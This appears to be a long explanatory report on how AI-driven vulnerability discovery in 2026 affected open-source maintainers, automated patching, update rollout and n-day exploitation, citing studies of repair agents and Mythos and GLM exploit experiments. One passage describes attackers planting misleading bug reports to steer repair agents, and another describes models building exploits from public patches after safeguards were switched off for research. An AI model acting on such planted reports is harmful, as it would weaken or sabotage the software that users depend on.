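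When a vulnerability report includes a fix, the maintainer doesn't have to write one from scratch. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Maintainers still have to review each AI-written fix, and how long that takes depends on the fix's quality.

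Another way to lighten the load is to keep fewer flaws secret. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, Cornelißen notes. Anyone can then check whether a flaw is already on the list or offer a fix. Attackers can read the posts too, so this makes sense only for flaws that would do little harm. In October Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a study of which flaws can be handled publicly. OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* explains that researchers will sort flaws in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, by risk and test whether developers can fix some of them in public.

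### Paying for maintainers' time

After flaws in PHP disrupted many websites in October, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued that open source needs more money and people. Quintin (2026) wrote in the EFF's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that nearly 70% of websites use PHP, yet a small number of volunteers maintain it in their free time. Quintin wants corporations to contribute money and staff.

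Companies have less reason to pay for a safer PHP because they benefit from it whether or not they do. This is also a standard argument for public funding, though the EFF appealed to companies. Funding is also unevenly spread. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely largely on volunteers, took in $2.4 million.

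AI and technology companies have made the largest pledges tied to the flood of reports. In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million in grants through the Linux Foundation (2026). GitHub promised a further $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding, according to its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund made up of credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). At least $35 million of the $53 million total is therefore not cash. Maintainers can use credits for more scanning or for drafting repairs, but not for living expenses.

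Reading the reports would not cost much. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the MDASH pilot, used to need 30 minutes to an hour to understand a security report before starting on a fix. At an hour each, one person could read all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports in about two and a half years of full-time work. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $12.5 million would pay for about 62 years of work. But the reports went to 680 projects, and each project needs someone who knows its code and has the authority to change it. Designing and testing a fix also takes longer than reading about the flaw. When the grants were announced, Kroah-Hartman warned that money alone would not solve the problem and argued for using it to help maintainers with triage.

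Part of the $12.5 million now pays for this. A grant from Alpha-Omega, one of the two bodies managing the money, funds a full-time security engineer for PHP projects for six months, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. In its first month, the new team consulted 35 maintainers and shared hundreds of potential flaws with projects, according to The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026). Those maintainers can now ask the team for help, but they also have hundreds more findings to deal with.

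## Writing fixes automatically and testing them

An AI agent can propose a fix for a few dollars. Checking the fix costs more, because a program that no longer crashes may still contain the bug.

### From a crash to a proposed repair

Suppose the scan library also has a flaw in how it loads black-and-white pages. Each byte holds eight dots, and every line of the page starts on a new byte. To work out how many bytes a line needs, the code divides the page's width by eight and ignores the remainder. A page 1,001 dots wide needs 126 bytes per line, but the code allows 125. If the page has 1,000 lines, the library sets aside 125,000 bytes and then writes 126,000.

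A fuzzer finds such a page, and AddressSanitizer stops the program near the end of the copy. A repair agent receives the code, the file that triggers the flaw and the crash report.

The agent first looks for the cause. The faulty division is in a function that finished before the copying began, so it doesn't appear in the crash report. The agent has to trace the number 125,000 back to its source. Four of the seven finalists in DARPA's contest used a separate component for this search, according to Zhang and colleagues.

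Next the agent edits the code and rebuilds the program. Rebuilding a large project can be slow. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that time. The agent then runs the triggering file again. If the program still crashes, the agent reads the new report and tries again.

All seven contest systems used some version of this loop. To check their repairs, six ran the project's own tests, three used a language model to judge the repair, and two fuzzed the repaired program.

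### Two repairs that stop the same crash

One possible repair adds a line to the copying code that stops when the memory is full. The other corrects the calculation so that it rounds up:

bytes per line = (width + 7) ÷ 8, ignoring the remainder

For a width of 1,001 this gives 126, and for a width of 1,000 it still gives 125.

Both repairs stop the crash, but the first leaves the faulty calculation in place. With that repair, the page loses about eight lines at the bottom, less than a hundredth of its height, and the user sees no error. The function that rotates pages uses the same calculation to allocate memory, so it still overflows. Most of the usual checks could miss these problems.

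| Check | Would it reject the wrong repair? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the program | No | Any mistake that compiles |
| Rerun the triggering file | No | Other ways to reach the same flaw |
| Run the project's tests | Only if a test uses a width that isn't a multiple of eight | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Fuzz again | Yes, if the harness rotates pages | Wrong results that cause no crash |
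| Ask a second model | Possibly | Mistakes that both models tend to make |

Fuzzing finds more inputs that trigger a flaw if it starts from the file that caused the original crash. In *PatchBench*, a test of repair agents, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of fuzzer for ten minutes each. The one that explored variations on the original crash found a median of 33 new triggering inputs per flaw, while ordinary fuzzing found four.

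A second model can assess things that no test covers, such as whether a repair fixes the cause. Lbath and colleagues report that a model's verdicts matched a careful human reading 85% of the time on one set of real repairs. At that rate, a maintainer with 40 proposed repairs could expect about six wrong verdicts and wouldn't know which ones.

### How many accepted repairs are wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the basic checks passed a wrong repair. They tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, which Team Atlanta designed for security repairs, on the 63 planted flaws from the contest. The agents received a triggering input and a crash report for each flaw. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and each ran three times. Software checked that the repaired program compiled, no longer crashed on the triggering input and passed the project's tests.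 Two people then independently reviewed the repairs that passed.

The study found that 20 of 53 repairs from Claude Code were wrong (38%), as were 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). These totals appear to count flaws rather than individual attempts, because Claude Code correctly repaired 33 flaws in at least one run, and those plus the 20 wrong repairs make 53. If so, a single run would probably get a larger share wrong.

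Many of the wrong repairs stopped the symptom without fixing the cause. For programs stuck in an endless loop, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. Other repairs fixed only one route to the flaw or changed what the program did. One produced the wrong colours at the edges of an image. Another removed a call that released memory, so the program gradually used more memory. In Wireshark, some repairs used the length stated in a network packet instead of the length the program had verified, which is the same kind of mistake as our caption flaw.

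Newer models are better at this but still make the same kinds of mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, choosing flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. On an earlier test, about a quarter of the agents' repairs closely matched the developers' published ones, which the agents may have remembered from training. The researchers therefore also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code.

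Each repair had to stop the original crash and related ones. It also had to pass the project's tests and produce the same output as a correctly repaired version on harmless inputs.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Also stopped related crashes | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
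| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw only increased Codex's success rate from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 flaws that no agent solved. The older contest systems did worse than general agents using the same models, partly because their designers had built in fixed steps to help weaker models.

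Shen and colleagues also describe a real case much like our page flaw. The programming language mruby passes up to 14 arguments to a function separately but packs 15 or more into a list. For one kind of assignment, its compiler miscounted and didn't pack 15 arguments into a list. When the program ran, mruby treated the first argument as a list and read the wrong memory. The developers corrected the count. An agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was a list. With the agent's fix, similar assignments elsewhere still caused the error. If the first argument happened to be a list, the program used its contents as the arguments and gave a wrong answer without crashing.

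A maintainer can't compare a repair with a correct version, because they don't have one. Comparing the repaired library with the old one wouldn't expose our wrong repair, since both handle widths that are multiples of eight correctly and the old version fails on the others. Eighteen of Codex's repairs failed only the comparison with a correct version, and a manual review found all 18 wrong. Another 126 passed every check, but about 7% of those left part of the cause in place. So of the 144 repairs that passed the checks an ordinary project could run, about 27, or 19%, were wrong.

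That is half the 2025 rate for Claude Code, but the two rates were measured on different flaws with different checks. The 2026 repairs were tested against more inputs that trigger the flaws, which removed some bad repairs, but the flaws were also harder than usual. The error rate should be lower for a simple missing comparison, like the one in the caption code.

People also write incomplete repairs. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the vulnerability. That study covered a much wider range of flaws, so it doesn't show how well people would fix the hard ones in PatchBench.

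Mierczuk and colleagues tested two 2026 models on six complex flaws and reached a harsher conclusion, that highly automated repair is more likely to change a program's behaviour, add flaws or hide them than to fix them. Trail of Bits objected that this benchmark misrepresents AI patching. The objection has some merit, because the test used only a few unusually difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models incorrect or incomplete information. On PatchBench, which also favours hard flaws, the best agents repaired more than half. But Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument, because it runs a repair programme with OpenAI.

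### AI-written repairs in real projects

That programme, Patch the Planet, has the clearest public count of accepted repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), published in June, reports that maintainers had already accepted 37 patches. The programme also added tests and fuzzing harnesses, which can help check later repairs.

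Trail of Bits records that by August the programme had reported 2,055 issues and written 679 patches. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the patches, or about 70%. The other 207 were still open, and none were listed as rejected. The larger backlog was the 1,376 confirmed issues that had no patch. Even with strong models and paid engineers, producing a patch fit to send to a maintainer took time.

Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. The agent tests whether each fix addresses the cause of the flaw without breaking the rest of the program, and sends on only the fixes that pass. The figure of 72 includes only fixes that projects accepted, so it doesn't give an acceptance rate. In July 2026, Google began offering CodeMender to customers as a managed service. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*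 that the agent confirms a flaw is real by building exploits and running them in isolated environments that the customer controls.

OpenAI's Codex Security works on a much larger scale. By June 2026, human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 of its fixes, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security drive on the company's own systems in which AI agents wrote all the repairs. OpenAI later withdrew 0.53% of them. Lbath and colleagues treat that low figure as evidence of expert-level repair, but it is a weak measure of correctness. A company withdraws a repair when someone notices a problem, and the wrong repair in our example could cut lines off pages for years before anyone did. OpenAI tests fixes again after deployment, which should catch some such mistakes. These tests also showed that some accepted fixes had not yet reached all the machines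 that needed them.

Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes have outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that had given Torvalds hope. People are sending fixes along with bug reports or instead of them, but someone still has to review the fixes.

AI has had good results with backporting, which means adapting an existing fix to an older version of a program. Kernel maintainers accepted every backport that the agent PortGPT submitted, according to Lbath and colleagues. The agent starts with a fix that people have already approved, so it doesn't have to work out what the code should do, which is the hardest question.

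Faster drafting has not yet led to faster releases overall. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 flaws handled by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to software makers. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days. Chrome, where Google owns the code and pays the reviewers, is an exception. Its median time to fix a flaw was 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026.

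### Why review limits the number of repairs

If an agent drafts repairs overnight for all 40 flaws in the scan library and eight of the repairs are wrong, the maintainer has to read all 40 to find the bad ones, because they all passed the same checks.

The maintainer still has to review each fix, which limits how much time the agent can save. The maintainer used to check and repair two flaws a week. If half of that time went on writing code, instant drafts would allow four a week and clear the queue in ten weeks instead of 20. To go faster, the maintainer would need quicker review, more reviewers or enough confidence in the fixes to skip some of the reading.

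The maintainer is also responsible for the change after accepting it. Whoever sent the patch may never return, but users will report any problems to the project, and later programmers will have to understand the code. Partly for this reason, the Linux kernel project requires a named person to sign off on each change.

One common problem is a regression, where a fix breaks something that used to work. Rejecting every overlong caption, for example, would remove the caption flaw and probably pass every test, but it would break archives made by scanners that wrote 70-byte captions. The maintainer may be the only person who knows about those scanners. Trail of Bits has released a tool that uses agents to search for regressions, which could make checking for them faster. But someone still has to decide which old behaviour to keep, particularly in software where a hurried update could cause an outage.

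Review also protects a project from deliberate sabotage. In 2024 developers discovered that a contributor to xz, a compression library used across Linux, had spent more than two years earning trust and then added a hidden way for attackers to get in. An attacker could disguise similar sabotage as a security fix, since reviewers have a reason to hurry and the fix often changes code that few people understand. A project that accepted any patch that passed its tests would be easy to sabotage this way.

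Repair agents add another risk because they read bug reports from strangers. An attacker could write a report that directs the agent to the wrong cause or leads it to remove a useful check. The report might also mislead a second model that reads it. Reviewers therefore need to examine the code change itself as well as its explanation.

For large projects, this work takes paid engineers away from other tasks. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). The article attributes the figures to unnamed foreign media, so they are best taken as approximate. If the team stayed the same size, the time left for everything else fell by about a fifth.

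Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* reports that Firefox had fixed 61 security flaws in February and 76 in March, before April's record. The extra work evidently continued after that spring, since the 27% figure dates from November. 何 reports that Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is optimistic that AI is moving quickly enough for engineers to fix flaws before attackers use them. Mozilla can move paid staff from new features to repairs, but the volunteer who maintains our scan library has no staff to reassign.

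## Getting updates installed

When the scan library's maintainer accepts the repair for the caption flaw, the project's code is fixed but users' computers are still vulnerable. The hospital's document archive has five more waits ahead of it. They might go like this:

| Wait | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release schedule | The maintainer publishes a new version of the library once a month | 17 |
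| Repackaging | The archive's maker builds the new library into its product and ships an update | 24 |
| Testing | The hospital tries the update on a spare system | 5 |
| Maintenance time | The archive may go offline only on the first Sunday of the month | 12 |
| Restart | One server keeps running the old code until someone restarts it | 2 |

That is 60 days in total. An AI agent that wrote the repair overnight would not have shortened any of them.

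### What happens during each wait

Microsoft publishes most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. A fix finished at a random point in a monthly cycle waits about two weeks on average. Software makers can release a fix early, but they save these emergency releases for the worst flaws. On 23 October 2026, two days after an emergency release, the PHP project warned of another flaw that could let attackers run code on a web server. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reports that the project left the fix for its next routine release because the flaw affected only sites with an unusual configuration. The project advised site owners to turn off the feature involved until then.

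Repackaging takes longer when many companies distribute the same code. A Java flaw disclosed in November affected Oracle's versions and at least seven other distributions, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (2026), an alert from CERT-SE, the Swedish government's incident response team. At least eight suppliers therefore had to ship the fix, followed by the makers of any products with Java built in.

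Users' organisations then decide when to install the update. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a summer survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). 83% of practitioners were concerned about the extra work from large numbers of updates, and 44% felt prepared for it. The post's author runs ActiveState, which helped pay for the survey.

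Updates often require a restart, because a running program keeps its old code in memory after the new version reaches the disk. Some systems can't stop whenever an update arrives, so their operators schedule maintenance windows. A bank may allow changes to its payment system only at night, and a hospital needs to warn its wards before taking the archive offline.

Automatic updates remove much of this delay. When WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, fixed two flaws that attackers could combine, it forced sites to update automatically, according to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*. Security firms still saw attacks within hours of the fix. Forced updates also keep site owners from testing the new version first.

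### How long machines stay unpatched

Researchers often summarise installation speed as a half-life, the time until half of the vulnerable machines have the repair. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated a half-life of about 55 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If machines kept getting the repair at a constant rate, the share still vulnerable after t days would be

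share vulnerable = (1/2)^(t ÷ 55)

A constant half-life would leave 1% of the flaws open after a year, but Verizon found that about 8% still were. Some machines evidently get updates much more slowly than others, so the half-life understates how long the last ones remain exposed.

Verizon's 2025 report examined flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as the gateways that let staff connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws over the year, and the median fix took 32 days. These devices should be among the first to get updates because attackers can reach them from the internet. Both reports cover a period when administrators had far fewer updates to install, before the surge of 2026.

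In October 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Only 85,000 of them, or 1.7%, were known to be using the latest releases available before the emergency patches. The true share was probably higher, because many servers hide their version number. Some Linux distributors also copy security fixes into an older version without changing its number.

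Dedicated staff may help teams fix alerts sooner. In the OpenSSF survey, 43% of teams with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. This is only a correlation, and organisations that can afford such staff may be better run in other ways.

### Fixed in the main code but not in the release

Some users install every update and still don't get the repair. Suppose everyone uses version 4.2 of the scan library while its maintainer works on version 5. The project keeps a separate copy of the code, called a branch, for each version. The maintainer adds the missing comparison to the main branch, which will become version 5, but also has to backport it to the 4.2 branch and publish version 4.2.1. If the maintainer forgets, the hospital's archive stays vulnerable until it moves to version 5, perhaps a year later.

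Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched open-source projects for missing security backports and found them "in the thousands". In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), an interview published in November, Nisimi says some of them leave serious vulnerabilities in popular projects. Nisimi was still scanning at the time, and the number is a rough total of search results, not a count of flaws that maintainers had confirmed.

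The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. In the most serious cases, the note attached to the change often cited a security advisory number, which is how Nisimi found them. Backporting depends on someone who knows which versions the project still supports, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects had a label meant to trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applied it or the automation failed.

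Nisimi's method would work just as well for an attacker, because the main branch is public. Working faster wouldn't help the hospital's administrators, because they have no update to install.

AI could help close these gaps. The kernel maintainers' experience with PortGPT showed that agents are good at adapting a fix that people have already approved. A project could run an agent after every security fix to draft a backport for each supported version. Someone would still need to review the drafts and publish the releases.

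### The update surge of 2026

Bank of America was one of the first large companies to add staff for the surge. It brought in 1,000 contractors in the second quarter, on top of 3,000 technical staff, to repair flaws that Mythos had found. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC in October that the bank had feared it could not fix them all quickly enough.

The exact cost of the patching is unclear. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026), which relays CNBC's report, puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars in the third quarter. But CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) reports that Moynihan's figure of more than $200 million also included fixing the bank's anti-money-laundering controls, and that he did not give separate figures. Moynihan expected the cost to fall and the contractors to leave eventually.

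Hendrix and Faler cite a report in The Register that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July monthly release, a record at the time. Its September and October releases were both much larger.

In 2024 an outside audit drew attention to one of the two flaws behind the PHP emergency, but the developers could not agree on a repair. Greig reports that they worried about breaking existing websites and forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody had shown that the flaw would let an attacker run code, so work on it stopped and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher from the security firm Calif, which had used AI to examine PHP, reported both flaws. OpenAI, Trail of Bits and the security company Wiz also found them.

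The fix came out 71 days later, on 21 October. The PHP Foundation had given it to large web hosts and software distributors in advance, on condition that they kept it secret. In the last two days before the release, rumours spread on social media, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and the foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. The foundation also accused Chainguard, a distributor, of publishing software containing the fix before everyone else could get it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

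Governments and companies took websites offline while they installed the update. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) counted dozens of sites, while Greig reported hundreds. Attack attempts began on 17 October, four days before the patch, and rose sharply soon after its release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

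*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) credits coordinated disclosure with preventing many break-ins, because it let the largest hosts prepare before the public release. The flaws were also hard to exploit, so it is difficult to say how much of the outcome was due to preparation and how much to luck. Cisco's Talos unit still estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched, partly because the project no longer repairs version 8.1 or earlier versions.

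In the week of 16 November, Calif announced the Java flaw, which could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Hendrix and Faler cite a New York Times report that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged organisations to install Oracle's fix immediately. *Oracle's 652 Security Patches Target Java, Critical Flaws* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that the fix arrived in a batch of 652 patches, only 11 of them for Java.

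### Did hurried updates cause the November outages?

The Java alert came during a week when large organisations had failures that looked unrelated. Most of the stated causes below come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause | Evidence that a security update was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
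| Microsoft | About 13 November | Defect in a network fix introduced over the summer | Weak: the purpose of the fix is unknown |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Malfunction in its network | None made public |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug affecting internal hardware systems | Moderate: second-hand accounts |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update | Weak: the purpose of the update is unknown |
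| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Routine maintenance | Strong: a senior official blamed PHP patches |

The aviation failure grounded flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had technical problems that week. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them.

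The NSA outage is the clearest case. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after people installed the October PHP patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance, which is consistent with Clayton's account. An update probably caused the outage, but it came 27 days after PHP released the patches, and Clayton's remarks don't show that the NSA rushed the installation.

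A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the bank outages to badly installed patches (Forlini 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives had told Congress the same thing. The executives would know the cause, but an engineering report would be better evidence than an account of what they told lawmakers. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages that week too.

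Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages but did not say which. Others told Forlini that security teams no longer have time to test every update. That makes harmful updates more likely but doesn't explain any particular failure. Large organisations also have outages in ordinary months. To show that the rush to patch has made outages more common, someone would have to compare how many failures updates cause now with how many they caused in earlier years.

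### Slow updates and harmful updates

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. The closure is disruptive, but a collapse would be worse. An administrator has to judge which risk is greater for each update. Testing is worthwhile if

chance of catching a harmful update × cost of an outage > days of testing × daily chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in

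Suppose 2% of updates would take a hospital's archive offline, at a cost of $1 million each time, and a week of testing catches three-quarters of those. Testing then saves an average of $15,000 per update. If the chance of a break-in through the flaw the update fixes is 1 in 10,000 per day, and a break-in would cost $10 million, a week's delay costs an average of $7,000, so the hospital should test first. Once attackers have a working exploit, the daily chance might rise to 1 in 1,000. The delay would then cost $70,000, and the hospital should install the update at once.

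Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed.

Testing is harder when there are many updates. The hospital could test 40 updates together in one week, but if the archive then failed, its staff would have to work out which update was responsible. Testing them one at a time would leave the last flaw open for most of a year.

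The usual compromise is a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines gets the update first and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the mail program that uses the scan library has a million users, and a faulty update would crash one computer in five. Sending it to everyone at once would crash 200,000 computers. If the company sent it to 1% of users and waited a day, about 2,000 computers would crash and the company could stop the rollout.

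In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update to its threat-detection data without a staged rollout. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it within 80 minutes. CrowdStrike has since staged such updates.

A small first group is unlikely to reveal rare problems. If an update crashes one computer in 100,000, a trial on 10,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one crash. Some defects also take time to appear. Microsoft traced its November outage to a fix it had begun installing months earlier, so a trial of a few days would probably have missed the defect.

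Releasing a security update in stages lengthens the patch gap for the machines that get it last. Software makers can shorten the stages when a flaw is dangerous. They can also give the fix privately to the organisations with the most users, as PHP did.

### Choosing what to install first

An organisation with hundreds of waiting updates has to decide which to install first. The simplest method is sorting by severity score, but too many flaws now score highly. In November 2026, roughly 7,900 new CVEs had high or critical ratings. Sorting by score can also rank an urgent flaw too low. The Java flaw, for example, scored 8.1 out of 10, which the standard scale classes as high, one level below critical.

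Evidence of attacks, such as an entry in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, narrows the list much further, but a flaw qualifies only after somebody has been attacked through it. Many organisations therefore also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

An administrator also needs to know whether attackers can reach the machine. During the PHP emergency, the security analyst Sanabria advised patching websites open to the internet first. PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, but Sanabria considered these low risk if strangers could not connect to them. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that CISA gave similar advice about Java. CISA told organisations to check their software inventories for copies of Java,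 including those inside other companies' products, and start with internet-facing systems. An organisation without an inventory can't follow this advice because it doesn't know where its copies of Java are.

CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization combines these considerations in a decision tree. The administrator asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers could automate the attack, and what harm it would do to the organisation or to people's safety. The answers determine whether to defer the update, install it at the next scheduled maintenance, install it sooner, or install it immediately.

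The mail program would get the fix for the caption flaw first, because any stranger can send it a file. The hospital's archive might wait for the next maintenance Sunday if only staff can add documents. If it also accepts scans that patients upload from home, it should get the update much sooner.

### Official deadlines

A 2021 directive ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw in CISA's catalogue by a set date, normally within two weeks for flaws with CVE identifiers from 2021 or later and six months for older ones. CISA can set a shorter deadline for a grave risk. The directive doesn't bind private companies, though many use the catalogue to set their own priorities. Two weeks is a demanding target, because with a half-life of 55 days and a constant rate of repair, about 84% of vulnerable machines would still lack the update by then.

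The UK National Cyber Security Centre's warning about a patch wave is non-binding advice, but the government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme sets a deadline. To earn its certificate, an organisation must install updates for high and critical flaws within 14 days of their release. The scheme is voluntary, but suppliers need the certificate to bid for some government contracts.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that make digital products to report any flaw in them that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. From 11 December 2027, they must also repair flaws without delay and provide free security updates for as long as they support a product, usually at least five years. Volunteers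 who publish open-source code without commercial activity are largely exempt.

This law will require the company that makes the hospital's archive to release a fix for the caption flaw, even if the company took the faulty code from a volunteer's library. The Act doesn't require the hospital to install the fix.

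## How attackers use the same tools

While the hospital waits for its maintenance Sunday, anyone can read the fix it hasn't installed. An attacker who sees the comparison added in the new version of the scan library learns that older versions, including the hospital's, lack it.

Before a fix is released, an attacker has to search the whole software library without knowing whether it contains a flaw. Afterward, by comparing the old and new versions, the attacker can learn that a flaw exists, where it is and what kind of mistake caused it. The attacker still has to work out how to reach the faulty code and exploit it, but that is a much smaller job. The comparison also works when the source code is secret, though it is harder because the attacker has only the compiled programs.

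Exploiting n-days, which are flaws that already have a public fix, used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry computer worm struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw it used. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 n-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. An administrator who installed every update within a few weeks would have patched most of those flaws in time.

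### From patch to exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much models have shortened this work. They gave six models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages. For each patch, the models received the code change, the severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. They had no access to the internet or the original bug report. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work.

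For 14 of the 18 patches, Mythos Preview produced an input that crashed the old version and not the new one. It turned eight of these into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to get these fixes from its public code into a release. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes but only two exploits.

The researchers then tested Mythos on 21 patches for the core of Windows, without source code. It built eight complete exploits for $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos crashed Windows through 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one rated unlikely. Administrators use these ratings to decide which updates can wait, so ratings based on what human experts find difficult may now mislead them.

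Neither test covered a whole attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections. The Windows exploits would help only someone who could already run programs on the computer. A real attacker also has to choose targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. In June, few attackers had access to Mythos.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

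Epoch AI addressed two of these limits in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) by attacking the full browser with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The experiment used GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had warned about the model's hacking ability in August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

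The experiment took advantage of how Mozilla develops Firefox. Its programmers work in public, so a fix appears in the code before it appears in the version people use. On the day a new version comes out, anyone can already see some of the fixes meant for the next one. Users can't protect themselves during this part of the patch gap because they have no update to install.

Ament and colleagues played an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM 5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model had to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, with the visitor only having to open the page. It worked offline and could use only information that was public when that version came out.

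GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The six-out-of-six result counts versions, so it doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

The model had to do more than read the published fixes. In one attempt, it used an upcoming fix for a memory flaw to gain some control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and added more stages until the attack succeeded. Every successful attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a public fix with a separate, unpublished flaw.

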